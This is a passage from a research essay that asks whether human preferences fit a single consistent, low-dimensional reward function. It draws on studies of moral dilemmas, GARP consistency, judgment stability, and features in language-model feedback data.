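| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

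A selector can pick a correct answer only if the model has produced one, so the samples include a correct answer at least as often as the selector picks one. In advanced mathematics, best-of-N raised accuracy by 42% with one reward model and by 3% with another, although both selected from the same language model's responses. The samples must therefore have contained many correct answers that the weaker reward model did not select. Drawing more samples cannot lower the chance of including a correct answer, so the falls in the first row also come from poor selection.

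Many of the differences between the two methods are within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues suggest that best-of-N does well here because every answer is either right or wrong, and they expect a larger gap on tasks such as judging whole proofs. Phi-3-Mini dates from 2024, so the results don't show how often leading models now produce correct answers.

A large N can also affect how well developers learn the reward. They often build training comparisons by drawing N responses and pairing the best with one of the others. Pukdee and colleagues show that a larger N makes each comparison more informative but leaves fewer comparisons between middling responses. Both responses come from the worse half of the reference policy's output a quarter of the time when N = 2, but less than once in a thousand pairs when N = 10. Their experiments support using a large N when labels are scarce and a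 smaller one when labels are plentiful.

### Questions without an answer key

These measurements rely on an answer key, which contested moral questions lack. Suppose people ask a chatbot whether a doctor may help a dying patient end their life, and every sampled answer is yes, with safeguards. All of the answers are acceptable to someone who agrees, but none are to someone who thinks assisted dying is always wrong. Coverage therefore depends on the person as well as the model, and a rate based on the average rater's verdict can hide the fact that coverage is zero for some people.

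Drawing more samples helps little if the model hardly ever expresses the view in question. If one answer in a million is acceptable, 8,192 samples have less than a 1% chance of including one. High coverage in mathematics is no evidence that the model expresses the view more often, because a model can solve nearly every problem and still take the same side in nearly every moral dispute.

Long tasks are harder to cover than single answers. If a system makes 100 decisions, and each is acceptable with probability 0.95 independently of the rest, all 100 are acceptable only about 0.6% of the time. A developer who tested the decisions one at a time would find high coverage for each decision, even though coverage of the whole task is very low.

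Coverage can also disappear when circumstances change. Before aircraft existed, nobody would have objected to a model that repeated the old rule about the air above people's land in every sample. Once aircraft arrived, that rule became unworkable, but every one of a thousand samples might still have contained some version of it. A strong penalty for departing from the reference policy would then have made matters worse by holding the new policy to that rule.

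## Whether people's judgments fit a single consistent ranking

Each of the six assumptions presupposes that the person has a reward function to learn. Someone whose choices follow a reward function must rank options consistently, because the function gives each option a number and numbers have an order. Economists and psychologists test whether people do this by looking for contradictions among their choices.

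### Transitivity and GARP

A ranking is *transitive* if A ranks at least as high as C whenever A ranks at least as high as B and B ranks at least as high as C. Suppose a traveller prefers the morning train to the noon train, the noon train to the evening train, and the evening train to the morning train. No reward function fits this cycle, because the morning train's reward would have to be higher than itself.

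When options combine several goods, a contradiction can be harder to see. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) covers these cases. Choosing x from a set of options reveals that x is at least as good as everything else in the set, and strictly better than anything clearly worse than some option in the set. GARP requires that if a chain of choices reveals x to be at least as good as y, no choice reveals y to be strictly better than x.

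Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested whether people's judgments satisfy GARP, using a dilemma about a country that is certain to win a war. It can bomb enemy cities, which kills civilians but ends the war sooner, or fight on, which kills soldiers on both sides. It can also combine the two. Here are the options in two of their scenarios, in millions of lives.

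| Scenario | Options (civilians spared, soldiers saved) |
|---|---|
| Each civilian death saves about 1.5 soldiers | (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 3), (1, 4), (0, 6) |
| Each civilian death saves about 3.5 soldiers | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) |

Suppose someone sacrifices two civilians when each death saves 1.5 soldiers but refuses when each death saves 3.5. Each outcome can be written as (civilians surviving, soldiers surviving). In the first case, they choose (0, 6) over (2, 3). Since (2, 3) is clearly better than (2, 0), this implies that they rank (0, 6) above (2, 0). In the second case, they choose (2, 0) over (0, 7). Since (0, 7) is clearly better than (0, 6), this implies that they rank (2, 0) above (0, 6), which contradicts the first ranking.

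The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices from budgets satisfy GARP exactly when they fit some continuous utility function that increases with every good. Guzmán and colleagues explain why the test needs such a condition. Someone who is indifferent between all options can choose anything, so a function that gives every option the same value fits any choices.

Passing the test shows that at least one sensible reward function fits the choices made so far. Usually many do, and they can predict different choices in new cases. Passing doesn't imply that any of them has few features or will still fit in another context. Someone who always spares as many civilians as possible also passes, so the test can't distinguish holding civilian lives sacred from giving them a very large weight.

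### The war dilemma

Guzmán and colleagues recruited 1,745 American adults online and asked them to choose what felt morally right in 21 scenarios. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Everyone answered two versions of each scenario. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other version, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

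A participant could violate GARP up to 152 times in one version. The table compares the baseline answers with simulated ones.

| Respondents | No violations | Median violations |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who chose at least one compromise | 59% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent apart from one random mistake | 39% | 1 |
| Simulated: each answer copied from a random participant | About 0% | 45 |
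| Simulated: random answers | About 0% | 61 |

In the other versions, 77% and 78% of participants had no violations. These figures include people who always gave the same extreme answer, which satisfies GARP automatically. The participants who compromised are a better test, and most of them had no violations either, even though a single mistake often produces one.

Guzmán and colleagues then fitted a function to the average answers. If c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, its value is

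v(c, s) = α^(1/σ) · c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · s^((σ−1)/σ).

α is the weight on civilians, with 0.5 meaning equal concern for civilians and soldiers. σ measures how strongly the answers respond to the number of soldiers that each civilian death saves. σ was close to 2 in every version, which makes the formula roughly √(αc) + √((1−α)s). α varied much more. The table also shows the best choice under each fitted function when 6 million soldiers and 3 million civilians are at stake, so that each civilian death saves two soldiers.

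| Version | Weight on civilians, α | Soldiers saved | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 4.0 million | 2.0 million |
| Baseline | 0.61 | 3.4 million | 1.7 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

A learner trained only on the version in which civilians supported the war would recommend killing more than twice as many civilians as people accept when the soldiers are volunteers. More answers to the same version would reduce the learner's uncertainty without correcting the weight it had learned.

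The change in weights is not a contradiction, because many people think it matters whether someone chose to take part in a war. The change was also orderly, since in 69% of cases a participant never accepted more deaths in a group when its members were unwilling than when they were willing. A reward function could represent this by including willingness as a feature that interacts with the number of lives. The learner would then need training data in which willingness varies.

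Guzmán and colleagues instead propose that the mind constructs a function for each dilemma and discards it afterwards. But if the mind always constructs these functions in the same way, they are equivalent to one permanent function of both the lives at stake and the context. The experiment can't distinguish the two. A learner needs the construction to be stable, and simple enough to learn from a limited number of contexts.

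The fitted function also describes the participants' average judgment, which may not match any individual's. If half the participants always spared every civilian and the other half always saved every soldier, the average would look like a compromise.

### Greene's objection

The psychologist Joshua Greene explains moral dilemmas as a conflict between an automatic emotional reaction against harming an innocent person and slower reasoning about how many lives would be saved. Greene and Fiery Cushman had suggested that this reaction can't be traded off against lives saved, so no compromise would ever feel right. Guzmán and colleagues presented their results as a refutation, since 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once.

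Greene objected in a 2023 letter to the same journal that the theory does not rule out compromises. He pointed out that the theory allows people to respond to the numbers at stake, and referred to a later version in which the mind combines emotion and reasoning into one judgment.

In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) argued that the theory cannot explain why the compromises were consistent with one another, and that the compromises themselves were not their main evidence. Simulated people who responded to the numbers as participants did on average, but did not maximise anything, had a median of 45 violations. The integrated version of the theory had been tested only on extreme judgments, and it describes no step that would pick the best available compromise.

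The reply identifies a real gap in Greene's theory, but people can make consistent compromises without weighing lives. Suppose someone always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers, whatever the numbers. Apart from rounding, these choices maximise the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved, so they satisfy GARP. Participants on average did not follow this rule, since they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Still, a rule of thumb can pass the test, and it may stop working as a guide to someone's values when the questions change.

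### Giving, gambling and shopping

Economists had already applied GARP to other decisions. In 2002, Andreoni and Miller studied giving by letting people divide tokens between themselves and someone else, where a token could be worth more to one person than to the other. Choi and colleagues asked people to divide tokens between two accounts. The participants knew that only one account, chosen at random, would pay out.

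A single mistake can violate GARP, so economists also measure how far choices are from satisfying it. A common index is the largest fraction e for which some well-behaved utility function ranks each chosen option at least as high as every option costing up to e times as much as the chosen one. A score of 1 means no violations, and 0.94 means that shrinking the budgets by 6% would remove them all. Choi and colleagues found average scores of 0.937 in 2007 and 0.881 in 2014.

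Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, studied whether people who choose consistently in experiments also do so in ordinary life. They asked 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain to make 22 gambling decisions. They also used two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases, treating each month's purchases as one choice from a budget.

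| | Gambling task | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | 28% | 16% |
| Average score | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| More consistent than their own choices reshuffled | 77% | 23% |

The average consistency scores for gambling and shopping were almost equal, but customers' scores on one were not correlated with their scores on the other.

The last row of the table suggests that the shopping scores are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. Chen and colleagues shuffled each customer's spending shares for meat and vegetables across the different budgets and recalculated the score. For most shoppers, the real data did not score clearly better than the shuffled data. Some of these shoppers may still have been consistent, since someone who spends nearly the same share on meat every month would score about as well after shuffling.

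A separate group of 302 customers made gambling, giving and food choices in the same experiment. The correlations between their scores were 0.41 for gambling and giving, 0.31 for gambling and food, and 0.25 for giving and food. Within the supermarket, correlations across different foods or periods ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. Seasons, discounts and the time of day affected how consistent the purchases looked. A test that fits one unchanging utility function to two years of shopping will count a shift in tastes between summer and winter as a mistake.

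These results cast doubt on the proposal that a learner could study people's mistakes in games with known goals and use what it learned to interpret their other choices. How reliably someone pursues their goals in one setting may indicate little about how reliably they do so in another.

### Choices that go in circles

A cycle can arise when different features decide different comparisons. Suppose a traveller takes the faster of two trains unless it costs over £10 more. Train A costs £30 and takes 60 minutes, B costs £22 and takes 70, and C costs £14 and takes 80. She picks A over B and B over C, because the faster train costs only £8 more each time. But A costs £16 more than C, so she picks C over A.

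The psychologist Amos Tversky reported intransitive choices in 1969, and papers on AI feedback such as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) still cite that work. It is harder to establish how common such choices are, because mistakes produce cycles too. If a traveller with a transitive ranking errs on 14% of her choices, she will produce a cycle among three trains about 12% of the time. Someone who guesses will produce one 25% of the time. Asking about each pair eleven times and taking the majority answer would reduce the consistent traveller's rate to about one in 500.

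A person's majority answers can form a cycle even if her ranking is transitive every day. Suppose she ranks three trains in the order A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Over many days, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A learner that pools the days can't fit one reward function to her choices, although each day's choices fit some reward function perfectly.

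### The same question asked twice

People often answer a moral question differently when asked again. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five. About a week later, they gave them the same dilemmas again. Nearly half of the ratings changed, and 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66.

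Reflection does not seem to explain most of these changes in ratings. In a third session, people who had changed a rating were more likely than others to change it again, which suggests they had not reached a considered view. Only about 17% of the changes came from people who reported changing their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas.

Two studies of kidney allocation repeated questions more often. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people complete up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Some pairs of patients recurred. In the larger of their two experiments, 52 people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time for controversial pairs.

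This kind of instability is compatible with a reward function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks a patient 86% of the time values that choice about 1.8 units more than the alternative. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted feature weights to each person's answers. As the model predicts, answers to the controversial pairs were more stable when the two patients' fitted values were further apart, with a correlation of 0.54. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness is not the obvious cause.

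A change in the underlying ranking is the harder problem for a learner. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 83% of pairs, compared with 89% for a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule. Limited data therefore account for much of the disagreement. The rest could come from random errors or a real change in how people decide.

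*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes in a larger group, 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. Each patient was described by eight features. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Models trained on separate sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart in time, although the correlation was only −0.12.

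People changed in different ways. Some relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them, while others kept using many features but shifted the weights between sessions. A model trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. In most tests, the error rate for the least stable group also rose as the training data got older. Independent random mistakes would make the model less accurate, but they would not make its error rate rise with the age of the data.

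A learner can't easily decide how to handle changes in a person's choices, because the choices don't show why they changed. Someone who stops considering a patient's working hours may have decided that they are irrelevant, or may just be tired. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), several participants changed their minds about a feature while explaining it. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. The learner should follow the later judgment if the change was an improvement, but the earlier one if the change was caused by tiredness.

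### Order and framing

People may also answer differently because the question has changed. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* found that people were less averse to sacrificing a guilty person than an innocent one. A reward function can include whether the person is guilty as a feature, just as it can include the soldiers' willingness to fight.

Other effects are harder to classify. In five studies with 2,204 participants, *What I don't know can hurt you* found that people were more accepting of a bombing that would kill a bystander when they knew nothing about the bystander. If participants assumed the bystander was probably an enemy fighter, they were responding to a difference in the facts. If they just found it easier to ignore someone whose identity they didn't know, a learner should probably not copy them. *Robots in the moral loop* lists time pressure and the institutional setting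 among other influences on moral judgments, and these may have nothing to do with what is right.

Order can affect the whole scale of someone's answers. Chen and colleagues cite research on "coherent arbitrariness", in which an arbitrary number that people see first influences how much they will pay, but they then respond sensibly to differences in quantity and quality, as in the earlier example of social security numbers. A buyer who has just thought of a high number may offer £20 for one bottle of wine and £30 for a better one, while a buyer who has thought of a low number offers £10 and £15. Both sets of answers are internally consistent, so a learner could pass every consistency check within one session and still learn a value that would have been half as large if the buyer had first thought of a lower number.

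### Feedback on language models

Developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators, which can create contradictions that no individual annotator has. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which three people each rank three answers transitively, but their pooled preferences form a cycle. One traveller's rankings from different days can also form a cycle when pooled.

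With the three rankings from the train example, two-thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match the first two figures, the Bradley–Terry model must give A a reward 0.69 higher than B's, and B a reward 0.69 higher than C's. It would then predict that only 20% of annotators prefer C to A. The reward function that best fits all three comparisons gives the answers equal rewards, and so predicts an even split on every pair.

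Pooling can also hide what people disagree about, even when there is no cycle. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second, but pooled pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish the two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result of this kind and concludes that developers need rankings of at least three responses to identify different types of annotator.

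Cycles occur in real feedback. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, describes them as clusters of conflicting labels on similar prompts and responses. It uses the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation, and corrects or down-weights labels that contradict a more trusted reward model. This may produce a better reward model, but data with the contradictions removed can't serve as evidence that people's preferences were consistent.

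Some annotators may also have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that depend on how the question is asked, and some reflect no preference at all. Researchers don't yet have tools to tell which kind a given answer is. Ordinary feedback data are poorly suited to this because they rarely include one annotator's repeated answers to every pair among three options.

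The kidney studies offer a closer test of the Bradley–Terry model because they follow individuals. They support its prediction that people change their answers most often on close calls. But Keswani and colleagues found that, among choices of equal estimated difficulty, people who used more features gave less stable answers. Under the model, stability should depend only on the difference in reward. Either the model or the weighted sum of features that the researchers used to estimate difficulty is slightly wrong.

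A learner can avoid assuming a single ranking by learning, for each pair of responses, the probability that people prefer one to the other. It then looks for a policy that no alternative beats more than half the time. In the three-way cycle, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* notes that this lets developers use everyone's data, including the cycles. However, the guarantee is weaker than low regret because it does not limit how bad the outcome is for people who would have preferred something else.

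### A test across contexts

The existing experiments each supply part of the evidence a learner needs. Guzmán and colleagues varied the context but asked each question only once in each version, while Keswani and colleagues repeated their questions within one context. A more decisive study would ask the same people to make repeated judgments in many contexts, then use their answers in some contexts to predict their answers in the rest.

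For the war dilemma, researchers could vary whether the civilians supported the war, whether the soldiers volunteered and which side started it. These three factors make eight contexts. Each participant would judge all eight in several sessions over months, with changes in order and wording that should make no moral difference. The researchers would fit one reward function per person to six of the contexts, with the three factors as features, and use it to predict the person's answers in the other two.

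Researchers would have to compare the predictions with how well people's earlier answers predict their later ones. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers to the same question agree only 76% of the time. Even a perfect model of that person could not predict more than 86% of their answers. The gaps between sessions would also help separate noise from changes in a person's ranking, since agreement between their answers should decline with time only if the ranking is changing.

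If the fitted functions came close to this limit in contexts not used for fitting, that would be good evidence that people have a single ranking that a learner can extend to new situations. If they fell short there even though each person was consistent within every context, the functions might be missing interactions among the three factors. Adding those interactions could fix the problem but would require more data. But if no manageable set of features carried over to new contexts, a learner would have to collect new judgments in each context before it could act well there.

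## Whether a few shared features account for what people value

Researchers who study what people value often end up with a short list of features. Psychologists summarise value surveys with ten values or five moral foundations. Simple formulas predict many answers to moral dilemmas, and a few dozen features predict much of the human feedback on language models. If people's values depended on so few features, a learner could estimate how much each one matters from a manageable amount of data. But a short list can also result from the questions researchers chose or the ways people differ.

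### What a short list can mean

Suppose three travellers care about four features of a train. The table shows how much each feature is worth to them.

| Traveller | £10 saved | An hour saved | No risk of injury | Well-treated staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 2 | 50 | 0 |
| Bob | 2 | 4 | 50 | 3 |
| Cat | 3 | 6 | 50 | 1 |

Researchers ask them only about trains that differ in fare and duration. They then fit a *low-rank* model, which treats everyone's rewards as weighted sums of a few shared components. One component is enough:

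(tens of pounds saved) + 2 × (hours saved).

Multiplying one component by 1 for Ann, 2 for Bob and 3 for Cat gives all their rewards exactly, so that component accounts for 100% of the variation. But the researchers could replace the last two columns of the table with any numbers, and every answer would stay the same. They therefore can't tell from the perfect fit whether the travellers care about safety or staff.

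If the researchers add trains with different safety records, they discover that safety matters most. But all three travellers give it the same weight, so an analysis of how people differ would still yield one dimension. A second would appear only if the trains also differed in how companies treat their staff.

A study can find that the options it tested vary along few dimensions, that people differ along few dimensions, or that the values themselves have few dimensions. A learner that has to act in new situations needs the third to be true. A low-rank fit cannot establish this, because it can never have more components than there are independent ways in which the tested options vary.

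### Value surveys

In research published in 1992, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked people in 20 countries to rate 56 items, such as "social order" and "an exciting life", as guiding principles in their lives. Schwartz had already proposed a set of broad values, including security, achievement and benevolence, and tested it by placing the items on a flat map, where two items were close together if people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. Ten values formed neighbouring regions around a circle. Two axes summarise the circle, one running from openness to change to conservation and the other from self-enhancement to concern for others.

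By 2012, researchers had evidence on Schwartz's circle of values from 82 countries. The circle appears in most samples, although neighbouring values often overlap. That year, Schwartz and colleagues divided it into 19 narrower values, so the data do not establish ten as the right number. A designer could use two axes, ten values or 19, depending on how much detail the task requires.

Moral foundations theory began with five concerns that its developers drew from anthropology and evolutionary psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They wrote a questionnaire to measure these concerns, and in 2011 they reported that five factors fitted the answers of over 34,000 people better than simpler alternatives. This structure has replicated less well than Schwartz's circle. In 2020, Iurino and Saucier found little support for the five factors across 27 countries, and a 2023 revision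 of the questionnaire split fairness into equality and proportionality, which makes six foundations.

Both research programmes look for correlations between people's ratings, so they find dimensions along which people differ. People in most countries rank benevolence near the top, but a value that everyone rated equally would not correlate with anything and would be missing from the results. The questionnaires also cover only what their designers thought to include.

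The scores only partly predict what an individual will choose. Their correlations with behaviour are usually weak or moderate, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. Someone who rates both honesty and loyalty as very important may or may not lie to protect a friend. A learner needs to know how the person makes that trade-off to find the weights in a reward function.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested the two main dimensions of the World Values Survey on choices between chatbot responses. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified these dimensions. One contrasts religious and traditional values with secular and rational ones. The other contrasts "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, with self-expression.

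The researchers recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four responses to each. For most requests, two of the responses were at opposite ends of one survey dimension, and a third was balanced. In every country, people's average choices centred on the balanced position but spread widely in all directions, so nationality is a weak predictor of which responses someone prefers. The experiment shows that people differ along these two dimensions when the options differ along them, but not that two dimensions are enough. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not cover all the variation in human values.

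### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Its dilemmas involve 20 kinds of character, including children, doctors, criminals and dogs, and vary in nine respects, such as the number of lives at stake and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. On average, people most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

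*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) compared simple models of these decisions with a neural network. In the simple models, each character has a value, and people tend to save the side whose characters have the higher total. An expanded version adds two moral principles. The network received the same information as the expanded model but could combine it in any way. For example, it could assign different values to a girl on the left side of the road and a girl on the right.

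*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) proposes a way to find what a simple model lacks when a neural network predicts better, and applies it to dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. The simple model's largest errors on individual answers may just be noise, so the method focuses on cases where its predictions differ from the network's. The network's success suggests that those answers were predictable. The simple model needed features for how the two groups differed, such as in age or sex, and adding them closed much of the gap between it and the network.

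This supports the feature assumption for these dilemmas, since a readable list of features predicted most of what a flexible model could. But the website's designers chose which features could vary. The dilemmas never mentioned promises or family ties, so no model fitted to the responses could show that people care about them.

The added features also raise a problem for reward functions. Suppose people save a group of children partly because the other group is elderly, beyond the value they place on each individual. The value of saving the children then depends on the alternative, which a reward function can't represent unless the description of the outcome includes who was in the other group.

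### Principal components of human feedback

Feedback on language models covers a much wider range of subjects, so explaining it with a few features would be more impressive. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) looked for such features in 550,000 comparisons, some from people and some from a language model. The researchers used an existing model to turn each response into a list of numbers (2,048 in the smaller model they tested). They subtracted the rejected response's numbers from the preferred response's, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences varied most.

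*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites two results as evidence that human values have few dimensions. Among the first 100 components, most of those that did best on some test category came before the 40th, and using more than 100 brought little further gain.

However, the components depend on the responses and not on what people preferred. Let z be the list of differences for one comparison. According to the paper's formula, the components come from the average of zzᵀ, a table that contains the product of every pair of numbers in z. If the annotator had chosen the other response, z would become −z, but

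(−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ.

The components describe how the responses differ, so they would be the same if every annotator had chosen at random. A small number of important components is therefore evidence that the responses tested differ along few dimensions.

The method uses preferences only to weight the components. With five labelled examples from each of five categories, such as humour and scientific rigour, accuracy rose from 71.4% for a single reward function to 90.0%. But 100 random directions reached 84.8% with the same number of examples, so the choice of components accounted for less than a third of the gain. In a larger model, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.1%, and the better of two sets of random directions reached 87.5%. The test measured adaptation to new categories of question, not to new people.

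### Readable features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, separate the features a dataset can measure from the preferences that annotators express. A feature is measurable if it differs between the two responses in enough pairs. It is an expressed preference if it also helps predict which response annotators choose.

They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each pair using a few features from a fixed list. A language model then gives each feature a short description, such as "uses emojis". They fit weights to the annotators' choices only after these steps. They did this separately for seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. For each dataset, 32 features were enough, with about four active in a typical pair. Longer lists barely improved prediction.

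The measure of prediction was AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which the first response won than to one in which it lost. Guessing scores 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that did not have to be readable. On average, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in six datasets.

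This is better evidence than the principal components that a few features account for what people value, because the weights come from people's choices. But the features do not capture a third of the reward model's improvement, and adding more of the same kind did not recover it. That third may come from interactions between features or from details that the autoencoder discards.

The features also vary between datasets, partly because the responses do. Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instructions. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model refused to answer. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed mainly in content.

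Ordinary sampling can hide entire dimensions of value. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Standard training methods struggled to learn preferences for either from such data, even from PRISM, which the researchers describe as the most diverse open dataset then available. Asking the model for diverse responses raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, and every training method learned better. If people rarely see a religious response, a model can fit their choices without a feature for religion, even if they are devout.

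The same feature can have a positive weight in one dataset and a negative weight in another. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes helped a response win on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots, but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding the context as a feature could explain such reversals, but it would make the list of features longer.

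A feature's weight may not reflect a value. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. A learner that treated the weight as a dislike of sustainability would give worse answers to people who asked how to reduce their emissions.

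### Predicting new people's choices

Low-rank methods need little data from each new person, but only if the features they found among earlier people still apply. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a bound on how far a model's average loss on its training data can differ from its average loss on the whole population. Suppose m people each give n answers, and the loss on each answer lies between 0 and 1. Let W be the average variance of the loss within one person's answers, and B the variance between people's average losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

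(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

More answers from the same people shrink W/n but leave B unchanged. With W = 0.09, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a hundred answers from each of 100 people give a bound of 0.043, and unlimited answers from the same people reduce it only to 0.042. One answer from each of 10,000 people gives 0.009. A dataset for finding shared features should therefore include many people, even if each gives only a few answers.

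Barreto and colleagues tested their method on simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 features, such as the length of a response. The learner was not given these features and had to learn its own. With 32 learned features and ten comparisons from each new person, it predicted about 70% of their choices. The simulation made everyone's rewards a weighted sum of the same features, so this result shows that the method can work when that assumption is true.

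Many tests of personalisation are set up so that a few shared features are certain to be enough. *LoRe* reported 94% accuracy on simulated users whose preferences were mixtures of ten existing reward models, so ten components were certain to be enough. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), which presents a newer method, also uses such mixtures as one of its benchmarks.

The evidence from real people is weaker. *LoRe* originally reported 71% accuracy for new people in PRISM, compared with 61% for one reward function shared by everyone. Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the released code, which stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists. The rejected responses therefore appeared with extra brackets and quotation marks, and a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%,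 which only matched the existing reward model that *LoRe* started from. *LoRe*'s developers indicated in private correspondence that the error had affected their published results.

Eldagla and colleagues then fitted a model with one shared set of weights and a personal adjustment for each annotator. They used data from 200 people in Community Alignment, half of whom had made at least 225 comparisons. Removing every personal adjustment changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For 60 new people, the shared weights alone predicted 66.6% of choices. Adding an adjustment fitted to five comparisons from each person lowered this to 65.4%, and fitting it to 50 comparisons gave 66.1%.

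To check that the method could detect disagreement, Eldagla and colleagues added some to PRISM's data by giving two groups of people opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore probably have detected a similarly strong disagreement in the original data. They caution that people may still have weaker individual preferences, or preferences that the model can't represent.

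Other studies have found some individual differences. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators, unlike the majority, prefer paragraphs to bullet points. Learning this one preference from 16 of a person's conversations improved AUC by up to 1.1%. They may have found a gain because estimating one number takes less data than estimating a set of personal weights. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that, with one language model, user profiles improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject, by as much as 7.4%. Written information about a person may therefore reveal preferences that their comparisons do not.

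It is also hard to judge whether personalisation has succeeded. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores for personalised responses correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and the person the response was written for might have disagreed with all of them.

Quite different reward functions can fit the same narrow set of questions, as with the three travellers, so the success of one shared set of weights does not show that everyone shares a reward function. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 annotators into two groups and fitted one set of weights to each group. The two sets had a cosine similarity of 0.37, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Yet their scores for the tested pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and their accuracies were almost equal.

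Such functions may give different answers on other data. Weights fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, while weights fitted to Community Alignment itself predicted 70.5%. The reward model that Eldagla and colleagues started from, which was fitted to neither dataset, predicted 63.6%.

### One reward function for many people

Even if everyone uses the same features, they may weigh them differently. Barreto and colleagues describe a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A system that ignores who is asking can give the majority's answer and disappoint the other 49% every time. If it gives each answer in proportion to its support, it disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that knows each person's preference can satisfy them all.

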